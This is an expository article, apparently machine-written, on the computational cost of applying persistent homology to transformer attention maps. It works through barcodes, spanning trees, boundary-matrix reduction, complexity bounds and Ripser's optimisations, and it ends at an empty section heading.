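# The computational cost of persistent homology on attention maps

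## From an attention map to a barcode

Persistent homology is a technique from topological data analysis, a field that describes the shape of data by counting its separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. The technique sweeps through all scales and records the scales at which each of these features appears and vanishes. The resulting list of intervals is called a barcode. Since 2021, researchers have applied persistent homology to transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, and in particular to the attention weights by which a transformer relates each fragment of a text to the others.

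The barcodes are the input to a detector, often a small classifier. Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021) say they were the first to try this, in *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, to distinguish machine-written text from human writing. Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, used barcodes to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. *Vulnerability Detection via Topological Analysis of Attention Maps* (2024) uses them to detect security flaws in source code, and *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) uses them to detect answers that a model has made up. Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTD*, use them to predict whether a generated program will meet the requirements in its prompt.

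Most of the texts in these studies are short. Kushnareva and colleagues cut theirs to 128 tokens. Voronkova and colleagues tested models with up to 34 billion parameters, but they classed coding tasks as "long" if the prompt had more than 500 tokens. Many language models now accept 100,000 tokens or more. Whether the technique is practical at that length depends on how much computation it needs, which in turn depends on details of the construction that are easy to miss in a quick description.

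### Tokens, heads and the attention map

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. BERT, an early transformer that much of this research relies on, also adds a marker at each end, so "I love you" becomes five tokens. Let n be the number of tokens.

A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Inside a head, every token i has a query vector q_i and a key vector k_i, which trained matrices produce from the token's current representation. The head scores each pair of tokens by s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d, where d is the length of the vectors, and turns each row of scores into weights:

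a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

The new representation of token i is a weighted sum of contributions from all the tokens, with weights a_i1, …, a_in. The n × n matrix of these weights is the attention map. No weight is negative and each row sums to 1, so at most ten weights in a row can reach 0.1, however many tokens there are. In a long text, almost all the weights are therefore small.

Decoder-only models, which include most large language models, generate text from left to right and use a causal mask. The mask sets a_ij to zero whenever j comes after i, so a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The map is then lower triangular, and its first row is a 1 followed by zeros. BERT has no causal mask, so its tokens attend in both directions.

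Every head in every layer produces its own map. The base version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 maps for a single sentence. In *HalluZig*, another hallucination detector, Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026) average the heads in each layer to get one map per layer. Kushnareva, Cherniavskii, Voronkova and their colleagues all keep the heads separate, so the amount of computation they need grows with the number of heads.

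### From weights to distances

To get from a matrix to a shape, take the tokens as the vertices of a graph, draw an edge between every two of them, and give the edge between i and j the distance

d_ij = 1 − max(a_ij, a_ji)

In the attention graph, two tokens are close if attention is strong in either direction. Under a causal mask, one of the two weights is always zero, so the distance is 1 minus the later token's attention weight on the earlier one. The graph excludes each token's attention to itself, which Voronkova and colleagues use as a separate feature in their classifier.

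The maximum is one of several functions that can combine the two weights. *The Topological BERT* (Perez and Reinauer, 2022) also tried the minimum, the mean and the product, and found that no function was best on all its tasks. Fewer of these functions work for decoder-only models, where the minimum and the product are zero for every pair. Every distance is then 1, and the graph has no structure.

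d_ij is symmetric and never negative, but it is not a metric because it can violate the triangle inequality. The direct distance between two tokens may be longer than the path through a third. The construction below still works because it needs only the order of the edges, but some of the shortcuts for long texts rely on the inequality.

### Four tokens by hand

Take a decoder-only head and four tokens, with invented weights:

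| | to token 1 | to token 2 | to token 3 | to token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from token 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| from token 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| from token 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| from token 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The six edges, from shortest to longest, are 1–2 (0.3), 2–3 (0.4), 3–4 (0.5), 1–4 (0.7), 1–3 (0.8) and 2–4 (0.9). These distances violate the triangle inequality because tokens 1 and 3 are 0.8 apart, but the path through token 2 has length 0.7.

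Adding the edges in this order produces a growing sequence of graphs, called a filtration. It includes the graph at every cut-off, so there is no need to choose one. Kushnareva and colleagues point out that the numbers of edges, components and cycles all change with the cut-off, and nobody knows in advance which cut-off is right.

We then fill in the triangle between any three vertices that are all linked to one another, the tetrahedron between any four such vertices, and so on for larger sets. These building blocks are called simplices. A k-simplex has k + 1 vertices, so an edge is a 1-simplex and a triangle is a 2-simplex. The filled-in object is the Vietoris–Rips complex of the graph, also known as the clique complex.

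| Distance | Edge admitted | Components | Independent loops in the bare graph | Loops still open in the Vietoris–Rips complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1–2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2–3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3–4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1–4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1–3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2–4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

At distance 0 there are four components, one per token. The first three edges, at distances 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, each merge two components, so three components end and one never does. The bars for connected components, called H0 bars, are therefore [0, 0.3], [0, 0.4], [0, 0.5] and [0, ∞).

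The edge 1–4 merges no components, because its endpoints are already connected. It closes the ring 1–2–3–4, so a loop appears at 0.7. At 0.8 the edge 1–3 completes the triangles 1–2–3 and 1–3–4, which fill the ring and end the loop. The loop's bar in H1, which records loops, is [0.7, 0.8]. The last edge completes two more triangles and the tetrahedron, and no new feature persists. H2 records enclosed hollows in the same way, but here it has no bar of nonzero length.

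### Why H0 is a spanning tree

Every edge in the filtration either joins two components or falls inside one. Kruskal's algorithm goes through the edges in the same order and keeps exactly those that join two components. The edges it keeps form a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the smallest total length that connects all vertices. The lengths of the finite H0 bars are therefore the edge lengths of this tree, and n tokens give n − 1 finite bars. In the example, the tree is the chain 1–2–3–4.

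The identity lets one compute H0 summaries directly from the attention weights. The finite bars add up to 1.2, which is 3 minus the total weight of the tree's edges (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.8). For texts of 128 tokens, Kushnareva and colleagues write the sum as 128 − M, where M is the total attention weight of the maximum spanning tree. The 127 finite bars add up to 127 − M, and the infinite bar adds 1 if it is cut off at distance 1. Cherniavskii and colleagues use the average bar length, which is 1 minus the mean attention weight of the tree's edges.

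The tree's shape varies from head to head. Cherniavskii and colleagues show two BERT heads processing the sentence "There is snowing today". In one, each token attends to the next, so the tree is a chain. In the other, all tokens attend to the end marker, so the tree is a star. Kushnareva and colleagues found that the weight is more concentrated on the tree in human writing and more evenly spread over all edges in machine-written text.

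### Two meanings of H1

The last two columns of the table disagree, and so does the literature. In the bare graph there are no triangles, so nothing ever fills a loop. Each edge outside the spanning tree opens one, and it stays open for good: the H1 bars of the example are [0.7, ∞), [0.8, ∞) and [0.9, ∞). Their number at any stage follows from a formula,

β1 = |E| − |V| + β0

with |E| edges, |V| vertices, β0 components and β1 independent loops. For the complete graph on four tokens this is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3. Bare-graph H1 thus holds nothing that the list of edges and the H0 barcode do not already contain, and once the spanning tree is there it costs next to nothing.

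In the Vietoris–Rips complex loops do end, and a program finds where by reducing a matrix. The matrix has one column for each triangle, in order of appearance, and each column lists the triangle's edges. The column of 1–2–3 contains 1–2, 2–3 and 1–3. Its latest edge is 1–3, so the program pairs the triangle with that edge. Both appear at 0.8, so the bar has length zero and is dropped. The column of 1–3–4 contains 1–3, 3–4 and 1–4. Its latest edge is also 1–3, which is already paired, so the program adds the earlier column to this one and cancels any edge that occurs twice. This leaves 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 1–4, which form the ring. The latest of these is 1–4, which appeared at 0.7, and pairing it with triangle 1–3–4 gives the bar [0.7, 0.8].

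Four tokens give only four triangles to process, but 128 tokens give 341,376, compared with 8,128 edges. These counts are for a single attention head.

Researchers use both versions, sometimes in the same paper. Kushnareva and colleagues count loops in the bare graph at a few preset thresholds, and separately compute barcodes with Ripser++, a program that works on the Vietoris–Rips complex. Cherniavskii and colleagues do the same. Samaga and colleagues also track loops in bare graphs, but from layer to layer, so a loop can end because an edge disappears in the next layer. The "H1 features" a paper reports may therefore have taken almost no computation or a lot, and readers can tell which only from the method section.

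The triangles are sometimes necessary. Detectors that compare a prompt with an answer treat the prompt's tokens as already joined; *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* sets all distances between them to zero. If tokens 1 and 2 are the prompt in the example, the bar of length 0.3 disappears and the finite H0 bars are 0.4 and 0.5, one for each token of the answer. This is the only effect on H0. But without triangles, the graph of a fully linked 500-token prompt contains 124,251 independent loops before any of the answer's tokens has joined. Voronkova and colleagues, who also use H1, compute it on the clique complex, where triangles fill all these loops from the start. The remaining loops leave the prompt, run through the answer and come back.

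### Four separate costs

Computing barcodes for a text starts with obtaining the attention maps. The model has to run, and the software has to return an n × n matrix for every head, which it would not otherwise need to keep. The next step is to build the complex by listing its edges, and also its triangles if the barcode is to record where loops end. The barcode is then computed by matrix reduction, which for H0 alone simplifies to finding a spanning tree.

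The fourth is summarising, because a barcode has no fixed length and most classifiers need a fixed-length row of numbers. The summaries that take little computation are the sum, mean and variance of the bar lengths, counts of bars that begin or end before some threshold, and the entropy −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is a bar's share of the total length. For the three finite H0 bars above, the entropy is about 1.08, just under the 1.10 that three equal bars would give. A more elaborate summary is the persistence image, which replaces each bar with a small Gaussian bump at the point (birth, death) and adds up the bumps on a grid of pixels.

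That last step can dominate the running time. Perez and Reinauer report that turning a sentence into persistence images and classifying it took about twice BERT's prediction time when they used only the graph, and up to 20 times when they added triangles. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of triangles, because the version with triangles also produced three images per head instead of two. They say the bottleneck was drawing the images from finished barcodes, which their software could do only on the CPU.

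## What the theory says about growth with tokens, heads and dimension

Drawing persistence images can take up most of the running time only when texts are short. The time this takes grows with the number of bars, which is n for H0 and at most about n²/2 for H1. The number of triangles grows faster, so in any method that processes all of them, this processing takes up most of the running time once texts are long enough.

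### Counting simplices

The attention graph links every pair of tokens, so once all the edges are in, every set of k + 1 tokens forms a k-simplex. The number of k-simplices is

C(n, k + 1) = n(n − 1)…(n − k) / (k + 1)!

which for large n is close to n^(k+1) / (k + 1)!. A feature of dimension p ends when simplices of dimension p + 1 fill it in. A barcode therefore needs edges for H0, triangles for H1 and tetrahedra for H2. The counts below are arithmetic from the formula, for a single attention head.

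| Tokens (n) | Edges (for H0) | Triangles (for H1) | Tetrahedra (for H2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 130,816 | 22.2 million | 2.8 billion |
| 4,096 | 8.4 million | 11.4 billion | 1.2 × 10^13 |
| 131,072 | 8.6 billion | 3.75 × 10^14 | 1.2 × 10^19 |

The longest text in the table has 256 times as many tokens as the shortest, so it has about 65,000 times as many edges, 17 million times as many triangles and 4 billion times as many tetrahedra. At eight bytes per triangle, a list of the triangles for one head on that text would fill three petabytes. Dropping weak edges shortens the list but makes the barcode less complete.

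Some methods use more vertices than there are tokens. Cherniavskii and colleagues compare two versions of a sentence using Representation Topology Divergence, a score computed from the H1 barcode of a graph with 2n vertices. For 512 tokens, the graph has 1,024 vertices and 178 million triangles, eight times the table's triangle count.

### Reducing a boundary matrix

The matrix of triangles and edges in the four-token example is one part of a larger table, the boundary matrix, which has a row and a column for every simplex, in order of appearance. An entry is 1 if the row's simplex is a face of the column's simplex, one dimension down, and 0 otherwise. Çetin and Yalçın (2026), in *Worst-Case Examples for the Computation of Persistent Homology*, work through the case of a single triangle. Tokens 1, 2 and 3 of the earlier example give such a triangle, with edges 1–2 (0.3), 2–3 (0.4) and 1–3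 (0.8). Leaving out the columns of the vertices and the row of the triangle, which contain only zeros, the matrix is:

| | 1–2 | 2–3 | 1–3 | 1–2–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1–2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2–3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1–3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The program treats every column as it treated the triangles. The lowest 1 in a column, called the pivot, marks the latest face. While an earlier column has its pivot in the same row, the program adds that column to the current one, using the rule 1 + 1 = 0.

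1. Column 1–2 has its pivot in row 2. No earlier column uses that row, so the edge ends the component of token 2 and gives the H0 bar [0, 0.3].
2. Column 2–3 has its pivot in row 3, which is also free. The bar is [0, 0.4].
3. Column 1–3 has its pivot in row 3 as well. Adding column 2–3 leaves 1s in rows 1 and 2, and the pivot now clashes with that of column 1–2. Adding column 1–2 empties the column. An empty edge column means that the edge joined nothing and opened a loop, here at 0.8.
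4. Column 1–2–3 has its pivot in row 1–3, so the triangle ends that loop at once, as before.

No column has its pivot in row 1, so the component of token 1 never ends.

Step 3 took two additions to find that edge 1–3 opens a loop. If the program processes the triangle from step 4 first, the triangle's pivot already identifies 1–3 as such an edge, and the program can blank the edge's column without adding anything. Chen and Kerber (2011) introduced this "twist" in *Persistent homology computation with a twist*. By working from the highest dimension down, they avoid reducing about half of the columns. According to Çetin and Yalçın, the packages Gudhi, Phat and Ripser all use it.

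The twist avoids little of the work when only H1 is needed. Each edge outside the spanning tree opens a loop, and in the full complex exactly one triangle closes each loop, which makes 130,305 triangles for 512 tokens. The columns of the other 22.1 million triangles reduce to zero, and the twist could clear them beforehand only by processing 2.8 billion tetrahedra. Ripser's shortcuts are largely designed to avoid these reductions.

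### From the matrix to a bound

With N simplices, the matrix has N columns. Each column may need up to N additions, and each addition may change up to N entries, so the reduction takes at most on the order of N³ steps. The shape of the matrix gives a tighter bound. Suppose the part of the matrix for one homology dimension has r rows and c columns, with r no larger than c. Every addition moves the column's pivot up, so each column needs at most r additions, each involving at most r entries. Reducing this part therefore takes at most on the order of r²c steps.

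For H1 the rows are edges and the columns are triangles, so r grows as n² and c as n³. The bound is therefore O(n⁷). *Average complexity of matrix reduction for clique filtrations* (Giunti, Houry and Kerber, 2021) gives the same figure. For dimension p the bound is O(n^(3p+4)), so each further dimension adds three to the exponent, and the bound for H2 is O(n¹⁰).

Asymptotically faster algorithms can compute barcodes in no more time than it takes to multiply two N × N matrices, which is about N^ω steps, where the best proven value of ω is below 2.3714. The difficulty was that matrix reduction must respect the order of the filtration, while fast linear algebra normally rearranges rows and columns freely. Morozov and Skraba (2024), in *Persistent (Co)Homology in Matrix Multiplication Time*, solve this by splitting the columns into a left and a right half. They reduce the left half, apply all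 its pivots to the right half in one matrix product, and then reduce the right half, repeating the split inside each half. Their method also returns the edges that make up each loop, which can be used to identify the tokens a feature involves.

For the full complex up to triangles on an attention graph, the N^ω bound is slightly worse than the n⁷ bound for plain reduction, because N grows as n³ and N^ω is therefore about n^7.1. Plain reduction benefits from having far fewer rows than columns, and a fast algorithm would have to exploit the same shape to achieve a better bound. Giunti and colleagues say that methods based on fast multiplication are slower in practice than column-by-column reduction.

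### Inputs that reach the bound

An upper bound may be too high, so several researchers have looked for inputs that attain it. Dmitriy Morozov built the first in 2005 by adding triangles inside a single triangle. Çetin and Yalçın replaced his arrangement with one that is easier to generate by program. It is a flat strip of s triangles, with s more triangles standing on its edges like fins. All edges enter the filtration first, then the strip's triangles, then the fins.

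When the program reduces the strip, the column of the i-th triangle becomes the outline of the first i triangles, which has i + 2 edges. A fin's column starts with only three edges, but it has the same pivot as a column of the strip. Adding that column moves the pivot to the next edge of the strip, which is already the pivot of another column, and this repeats to the end of the strip. The first fin requires s additions and the second s − 1, and the added columns have up to s + 2 entries. The total is about s³/3 operations on a complex of 8s + 3 simplices, so the growth is cubic in the number of simplices.

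The twist reduces the number of operations but not the exponent, because it saves operations only in the edge columns and the cubic growth comes from the triangles. For s = 5, the standard algorithm needed 380 operations and the twist needed 248. A look-ahead variant, which immediately applies each finished column to every later column with an entry in its pivot row, needed as many operations as the standard algorithm.

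A Vietoris–Rips complex cannot contain the strip in this form, because each triangle in such a complex appears as soon as its last edge does. Çetin and Yalçın therefore cut each triangle in two. They prove that the growth is still cubic and that points in ordinary Euclidean space can produce the modified strip. Cubic growth would therefore be possible even if attention distances satisfied the triangle inequality, which they do not.

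These examples are sparse, however. Their edges and triangles grow only in proportion to their vertices, whereas a full attention graph eventually links every pair of tokens. Giunti and colleagues settled the full case by constructing an order of edges, and of the triangles that share a longest edge, for which the H1 reduction actually takes on the order of n⁷ steps. The reduction first produces about n² "fat" columns with about n² entries each. It then adds about n² of these columns to each of about n³ later columns, which gives n² × n² × n³ = n⁷ steps.

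The definition of attention allows a map with this order. Every pair of tokens gets a tiny weight, the weights differ just enough to sort the edges as required, and each token's attention to itself takes up the rest of its row, so that every row sums to 1. A trained head is very unlikely to look like this.

### Polynomial, not exponential

Counting simple cycles takes exponential time in the worst case, but computing one-dimensional barcode features does not, although Cherniavskii and colleagues write that both do.

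A simple cycle is a closed path that visits no vertex twice. The complete graph on four tokens has seven simple cycles (four triangles and three cycles of length four) but only three independent loops. With ten tokens, it has 556,014 simple cycles and 36 independent loops. Listing all the cycles can therefore take exponential time, so Cherniavskii and colleagues stop their search after a preset number. They count cycles in the directed graph, where each link runs from a token to one it attends to. The causal mask in a decoder-only model removes this problem, because a path that leaves a token can never return to it.

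An H1 barcode has at most one bar for each edge outside the spanning tree, rather than one for every cycle, so it has fewer than n²/2 bars. Matrix reduction finds them in O(n⁷) steps. Computing the barcode in every dimension would make the work grow exponentially, since n tokens have 2^n − 1 non-empty subsets and each of them is a simplex. The studies of attention maps stop at H1 or slightly above.

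Even after the correction, H1 requires a lot of computation. At 512 tokens n⁷ is about 9 × 10^18, more operations than anyone could run for every head of every text. But polynomial running time grows by a fixed factor only when the text doubles in length, whereas exponential running time would do so with each added token. It is therefore reasonable to estimate the exponent on real inputs, and measured running times can be extrapolated with some confidence.

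### Why typical inputs run faster

The boundary matrix starts out almost empty, with three 1s in each triangle's column. The reduction takes n⁷ steps only if it fills the matrix with about n⁴ entries. Giunti and colleagues studied how often that happens, which depends on the effect of adding each edge.

If the edge completes at least one triangle, one of those triangles has a column whose pivot is that edge. No earlier column can have the same pivot, so this column keeps its three entries. A long column can arise only from an edge that completes no triangle and opens a loop that stays open for a while. Such edges are common early in the filtration and rare later, because in a dense graph almost any two vertices have a neighbour in common. In a random graph with n vertices, the loops are very likely gone once the share of admitted edges exceeds a constant times √(log n / n). For 4,096 vertices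 the square root is about 0.045, so the long columns belong to a small early part of the filtration.

Giunti and colleagues used this argument to bound the expected cost for two kinds of random input, then measured the cost for both. In the first, the edges arrive in random order. In the second, the vertices are random points in a cube and the edges arrive in order of length. For the measurements, they placed the points in a unit square and averaged the results over 100 random inputs at each size.

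| Input | Entries after reduction: bound | Entries: measured | Steps: bound | Steps: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | n⁴ | – | n⁷ | – |
| Random edge order | n³ log n | n^2.08 | n⁶ log n | n^5.07 |
| Random points | n² log² n | n^2.01 | n⁵ log² n | n^3.73 |

The reduced matrix has fewer entries than the original, which has about n³/2. The measured number of steps is also well below the proven bound in both cases, and for random points its growth is not far above the n³ growth in the number of triangles. This agrees with a common remark in the literature that matrix reduction is close to linear in the number of simplices in practice. For H1, a number of steps that is linear in the simplices is still cubic in the tokens.

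An attention head does not clearly resemble any one row of the table. The proof for random points needs a metric, which attention distances do not form, and a random edge order ignores the patterns that heads follow. Some of these patterns make the computation easier. In the star-shaped BERT head described earlier, the edges to the end marker come first, so each later edge immediately completes a triangle with the marker and no loop opens. Cherniavskii and colleagues found no H1 bar in that head, and one H1 bar in the head where each token attends to the next. Two heads with the same number of tokens can therefore need quite different amounts of computation, and an exponent measured on random points is at best a rough guide for either.

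### Components and bare-graph loops

None of this affects H0, which can be computed from a spanning tree without matrix reduction. Kruskal's algorithm sorts the n²/2 edges and goes through them once, which takes O(n² log n) steps, nearly all for the sorting.

Prim's algorithm avoids the sort. It starts a tree from one token and repeatedly adds the closest token not yet in the tree. It stores each remaining token's shortest distance to the tree and updates these distances after every addition. This takes n rounds of at most n steps, or O(n²) time. Any exact algorithm has to read the attention weights, whose number also grows as n², so none can improve on Prim's by more than a constant factor.

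The model itself performs more operations than this. Cherniavskii and colleagues give the complexity of producing one attention map as O(n²D + nD²), where D is the length of the vector that represents a token. In BERT-base, D is 768. Computing H0 therefore adds relatively few operations to those the model has to perform anyway. Its share of the running time may be larger, since a GPU performs the model's multiplications in parallel while Prim's rounds have to run one after another.

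The number of loops in the bare graph, β1, equals the number of edges minus the number of vertices plus the number of components, and one pass of Kruskal's algorithm gives these counts at every threshold. Researchers who need only the number of loops, and not the distance at which triangles fill them, can compute it in O(n² log n) time.

### Edges that come and go

The bounds so far assume that edges are only added. Samaga and colleagues follow the attention graph from layer to layer, where edges also disappear, so they need a generalisation of persistent homology called zigzag persistence. The formula for β1 still gives the number of loops in each layer. The extra work is deciding which loops in one layer are the same as loops in the next.

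Allowing deletions makes the algebra harder, because the order in which to eliminate rows and columns is no longer known in advance. The first algorithms took time cubic in m, the number of additions and deletions. Milosavljević, Morozov and Škraba, in *Zigzag Persistent Homology in Matrix Multiplication Time*, reduced this to M(m) + m² log² m, where M(m) is the time to multiply two m × m matrices. Tamal Dey, a co-author of *HalluZig*, and Tao Hou later showed how to convert a zigzag sequence into an ordinary filtration, so that standard programs can process it in the standard time. Samaga and colleagues use software built on that conversion.

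They also say that an earlier algorithm by Dey and Hou, which takes near-linear time but works only on graphs, could potentially be used. The difference would be large for long texts. Samaga and colleagues keep the strongest 10% of the attention weights in each layer, so the number of edges still grows as n². With a fixed number of layers, m also grows as n². Matrix-multiplication time is then about n^4.7, while near-linear time is about n² times some logarithmic factors. The n^4.7 bound is for the worst case. The software may run much faster in practice, as ordinary reduction can, but only the graph algorithm guarantees a faster time.

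### How much better could an algorithm be?

Milosavljević and colleagues left open whether matrix-multiplication time is optimal, even for ordinary persistence. In 2014, Herbert Edelsbrunner and Salman Parsa gave a partial answer by showing how to turn any sparse matrix with m nonzero entries into a simplicial complex with on the order of m simplices, whose Betti numbers determine the rank of the matrix. Betti numbers are the feature counts β0, β1 and so on at one stage of a filtration. Barcodes give these counts, so a faster general algorithm for barcodes would also provide a faster way to compute the rank of sparse matrices, a problem people have worked on for decades.

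The result applies to arbitrary complexes and measures running time by the number of simplices, so it does not prove that computing the H1 barcode of an attention graph requires n³ steps. The n²/2 distances determine the whole complex, and an algorithm that works from them might not need to process most of the triangles.

One way to do so is to shrink the complex first, by collapsing simplices without changing its homology. Milosavljević and colleagues note that finding the order of collapses that leaves the fewest cells is NP-hard, so in general no efficient algorithm for it is known. Programs have to rely on heuristics, which may remove nearly all the cells from some inputs and few from others.

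### What the heads add

The barcode of one attention map does not depend on any other. If one barcode costs T(n), a model with L layers of h heads costs

L × h × T(n)

per text. Doubling the number of heads doubles the work. It need not double the waiting time, because the heads can go to different processors that never have to communicate. Inside a single reduction that is much harder to arrange, since each column may depend on the columns to its left. Averaging the heads of a layer, as Samaga and colleagues do, divides the number of barcodes by h. They acknowledge that the average may hide an unusual signal from a single head, and that a head-by-head analysis would cost significantly more.

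Tokens and homology dimension determine the exponent. The table shows how much the work for one head grows when the text doubles in length, using factors calculated from the growth rates above.

| Computation for one head | Growth | Factor when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| H0 with Prim's algorithm | n² | 4 |
| Listing all triangles for H1 | n³ | 8 |
| H1 reduction, measured on random points | n^3.73 | 13 |
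| H1 reduction, measured on random edge orders | n^5.07 | 34 |
| H1 reduction, worst case | n⁷ | 128 |
| Listing all tetrahedra for H2 | n⁴ | 16 |
| H2 reduction, upper bound | n¹⁰ | 1,024 |

A single head produces more triangles for a text of 4,096 tokens (11.4 billion) than all 144 heads of BERT-base produce for a text of 512 (3.2 billion).

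## What Ripser and its successors save

A program can find the H1 barcode of an attention head without processing most of its triangles. Ulrich Bauer's Ripser, released in 2016, computes H1 for a benchmark set of 4,096 points in under a minute on a laptop. *Ripser* (Bauer, 2019) describes four optimisations of matrix reduction that make this possible. The program also ignores all distances above a certain cut-off, which does not change the barcode.

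### Columns for edges instead of triangles

Ripser transposes the boundary matrix to avoid the millions of triangle columns that reduce to zero. Each edge gets a column that lists the triangles containing it, and the program works from the latest edge back to the earliest. This computes cohomology, the dual of homology. Transposing a matrix doesn't change its rank, so the barcode stays the same. For 512 tokens, the transposed matrix has 130,816 edge columns instead of 22.2 million triangle columns.

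The change saves little computation on its own. The edge columns are long, with 510 triangles each at the start, and those of the spanning tree's edges still reduce to zero. Such columns are slow to reduce because the additions continue until no entries are left. Clearing, Bauer's name for Chen and Kerber's twist, skips them. The H0 computation has already identified the tree's edges, so the program can leave out their columns and reduce only the other 130,305, none of which reduces to zero.

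Bauer counts the matrix columns that must be reduced for 192 points up to H2. Homology requires reducing 56.1 million columns, or 54.9 million with clearing, while cohomology requires 1.18 million, or 1.16 million with clearing. Clearing removes only 18,336 columns from the cohomology computation, but without it cohomology was no faster than homology in practice. Together, the two optimisations mainly save time. The worst-case bound is still n⁷ because each of the remaining columns can hold far more entries.

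In the four-token example, clearing removes the tree edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, so three columns remain. The program pairs each edge with the earliest triangle in its column, taking tied triangles in the same order as before:

1. Edge 2–4 pairs with triangle 1–2–4. Both appear at 0.9, so the bar has length zero.
2. Edge 1–3 pairs with triangle 1–2–3. Both appear at 0.8.
3. Edge 1–4 lies in 1–3–4, which appears at 0.8, and in 1–2–4, which appears at 0.9. It pairs with 1–3–4 and gives the bar [0.7, 0.8].

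No two columns have the same pivot, so the program adds no columns together. Reducing the four triangle columns takes three additions, and two of those only empty the column for triangle 2–3–4.

### Recomputing columns instead of storing them

Ripser does not store the matrix. A formula assigns a number to every simplex, and the program can use an edge's number and the distances to list the triangles that contain the edge whenever it needs them. Ripser stores the pivots and a record of which columns it combined, and it discards each reduced column once it has found its pivot.

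Bauer wanted to save memory and expected the program to run more slowly as a result. It ran faster instead, because modern processors do arithmetic much more quickly than they fetch data from memory. Ripser still keeps the distances in memory, at four bytes per pair of tokens, so one head needs 34 MB for 4,096 tokens and 34 GB for 131,072.

### Apparent pairs

An edge and a triangle form an apparent pair if the edge is the latest edge of the triangle and the triangle is the earliest one that contains the edge. In the example, edge 1–3 and triangle 1–2–3 form an apparent pair, as do 2–4 and 1–2–4. No column addition can change such a pair, and Ripser can recognise it from the distances alone, so it saves time and memory by leaving these edges out of its list of columns. When Ripser must build a column, it stops at the first triangle that appears together with the edge, provided that triangle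 isn't already paired with another edge. Bauer calls the result an emergent pair.

Bauer proves that if all distances are different, the zero-length pairs in H1 are exactly the apparent pairs. Every edge column that still needs reduction then corresponds to a bar of nonzero length. In the 2,000-point dragon benchmark, only 576 of 1,386,646 edge columns still need reduction.

Bauer measured the effect by switching the optimisations on one after another. Every version in the table uses cohomology and clearing.

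| Version of Ripser | sphere3, 192 points, up to H2 | dragon, 2,000 points, up to H1 | fractal-r, 512 points, up to H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix in memory | 15.3 s, 4.1 GB | – | – |
| Reduced columns discarded | 5.6 s, 196 MB | 40.3 s, 252 MB | 191 s, 1.8 GB |
| With emergent pairs | 1.0 s, 196 MB | 2.9 s, 202 MB | 13.6 s, 1.7 GB |
| Apparent pairs skipped as well | 0.66 s, 116 MB | 2.4 s, 97 MB | 5.5 s, 518 MB |

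For H1 on the dragon, the emergent-pair shortcut brings most of the speed, and skipping apparent pairs halves the memory.

### The enclosing radius

For each point, take the distance to the point farthest from it. The smallest of these values is the enclosing radius,

R = min_i max_j d_ij

At distance R, at least one point has an edge to every other point. Triangles that meet at that point then fill any loop, so every existing loop ends by R and any later one is filled as soon as it forms. Ripser can therefore ignore edges longer than R without changing the barcode. In the four-token example, R is 0.8, so Ripser can skip edge 2–4 and its two triangles.

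The cut saves time and memory, but how much depends on the data. Burella Pérez, Hauke and colleagues (2021), in *giotto-ph*, computed barcodes up to H7 for 50 random points. The run took seconds with the cut and had not finished after two hours without it. The saving is smaller on the dragon data set, where Bauer's count of edge columns is 31% lower than the full graph would give.

Attention graphs could benefit more than point clouds because each row of the attention map sums to 1. Suppose every token gives a weight of at least 0.3 to one hub, as could happen in the star-shaped BERT head. The enclosing radius is then at most 0.7, so weights below 0.3 can be ignored, and each row can contain at most three weights of 0.3 or more. For 4,096 tokens, this leaves at most 12,288 of 8.4 million edges, and the barcode is still exact. In general, if the smallest hub weight is w, at most n/w edges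 remain for n tokens.

A single token that barely attends to the hub can spoil this, since R depends on the weakest link to the hub. In a decoder-only model, the hub must also be near the beginning of the text. A token at position x divides its attention among the x − 1 tokens before it, so its weakest link to them is at most 1/(x − 1). For that link to have a weight of 0.3, the hub must be one of the first four tokens. In a head where each token attends mainly to its neighbour, R is close to 1 and the cut removes almost nothing.

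### Ripser against earlier programs

Bauer compared Ripser with four other programs, Dionysus, DIPHA, Gudhi and Eirene, on a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory. The table gives the fastest of the four in each case.

| Data set | Points | Up to | Fastest earlier program | Ripser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sphere3 | 192 | H2 | Eirene: 11.7 s, 1.6 GB | 0.66 s, 116 MB |
| fractal-r | 512 | H2 | Eirene: 33.1 s, 5.6 GB | 5.5 s, 518 MB |
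| dragon | 2,000 | H1 | Eirene: 95.0 s, 8.0 GB | 2.4 s, 97 MB |
| o3, distances up to 1.4 | 4,096 | H3 | Eirene: 159 s, 14.9 GB | 43.1 s, 1.1 GB |
| torus4, distances up to 0.15 | 50,000 | H2 | Gudhi: 571 s, 22.7 GB | 117 s, 8.0 GB |

In the last row, the threshold of 0.15 leaves roughly 2.2 million edges, less than 0.2% of the 1.25 billion pairs, so the result does not show that Ripser can handle every set of 50,000 points. An attention graph would have a similar share of edges only after its weak links had been removed.

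### Graphics processors and multicore machines

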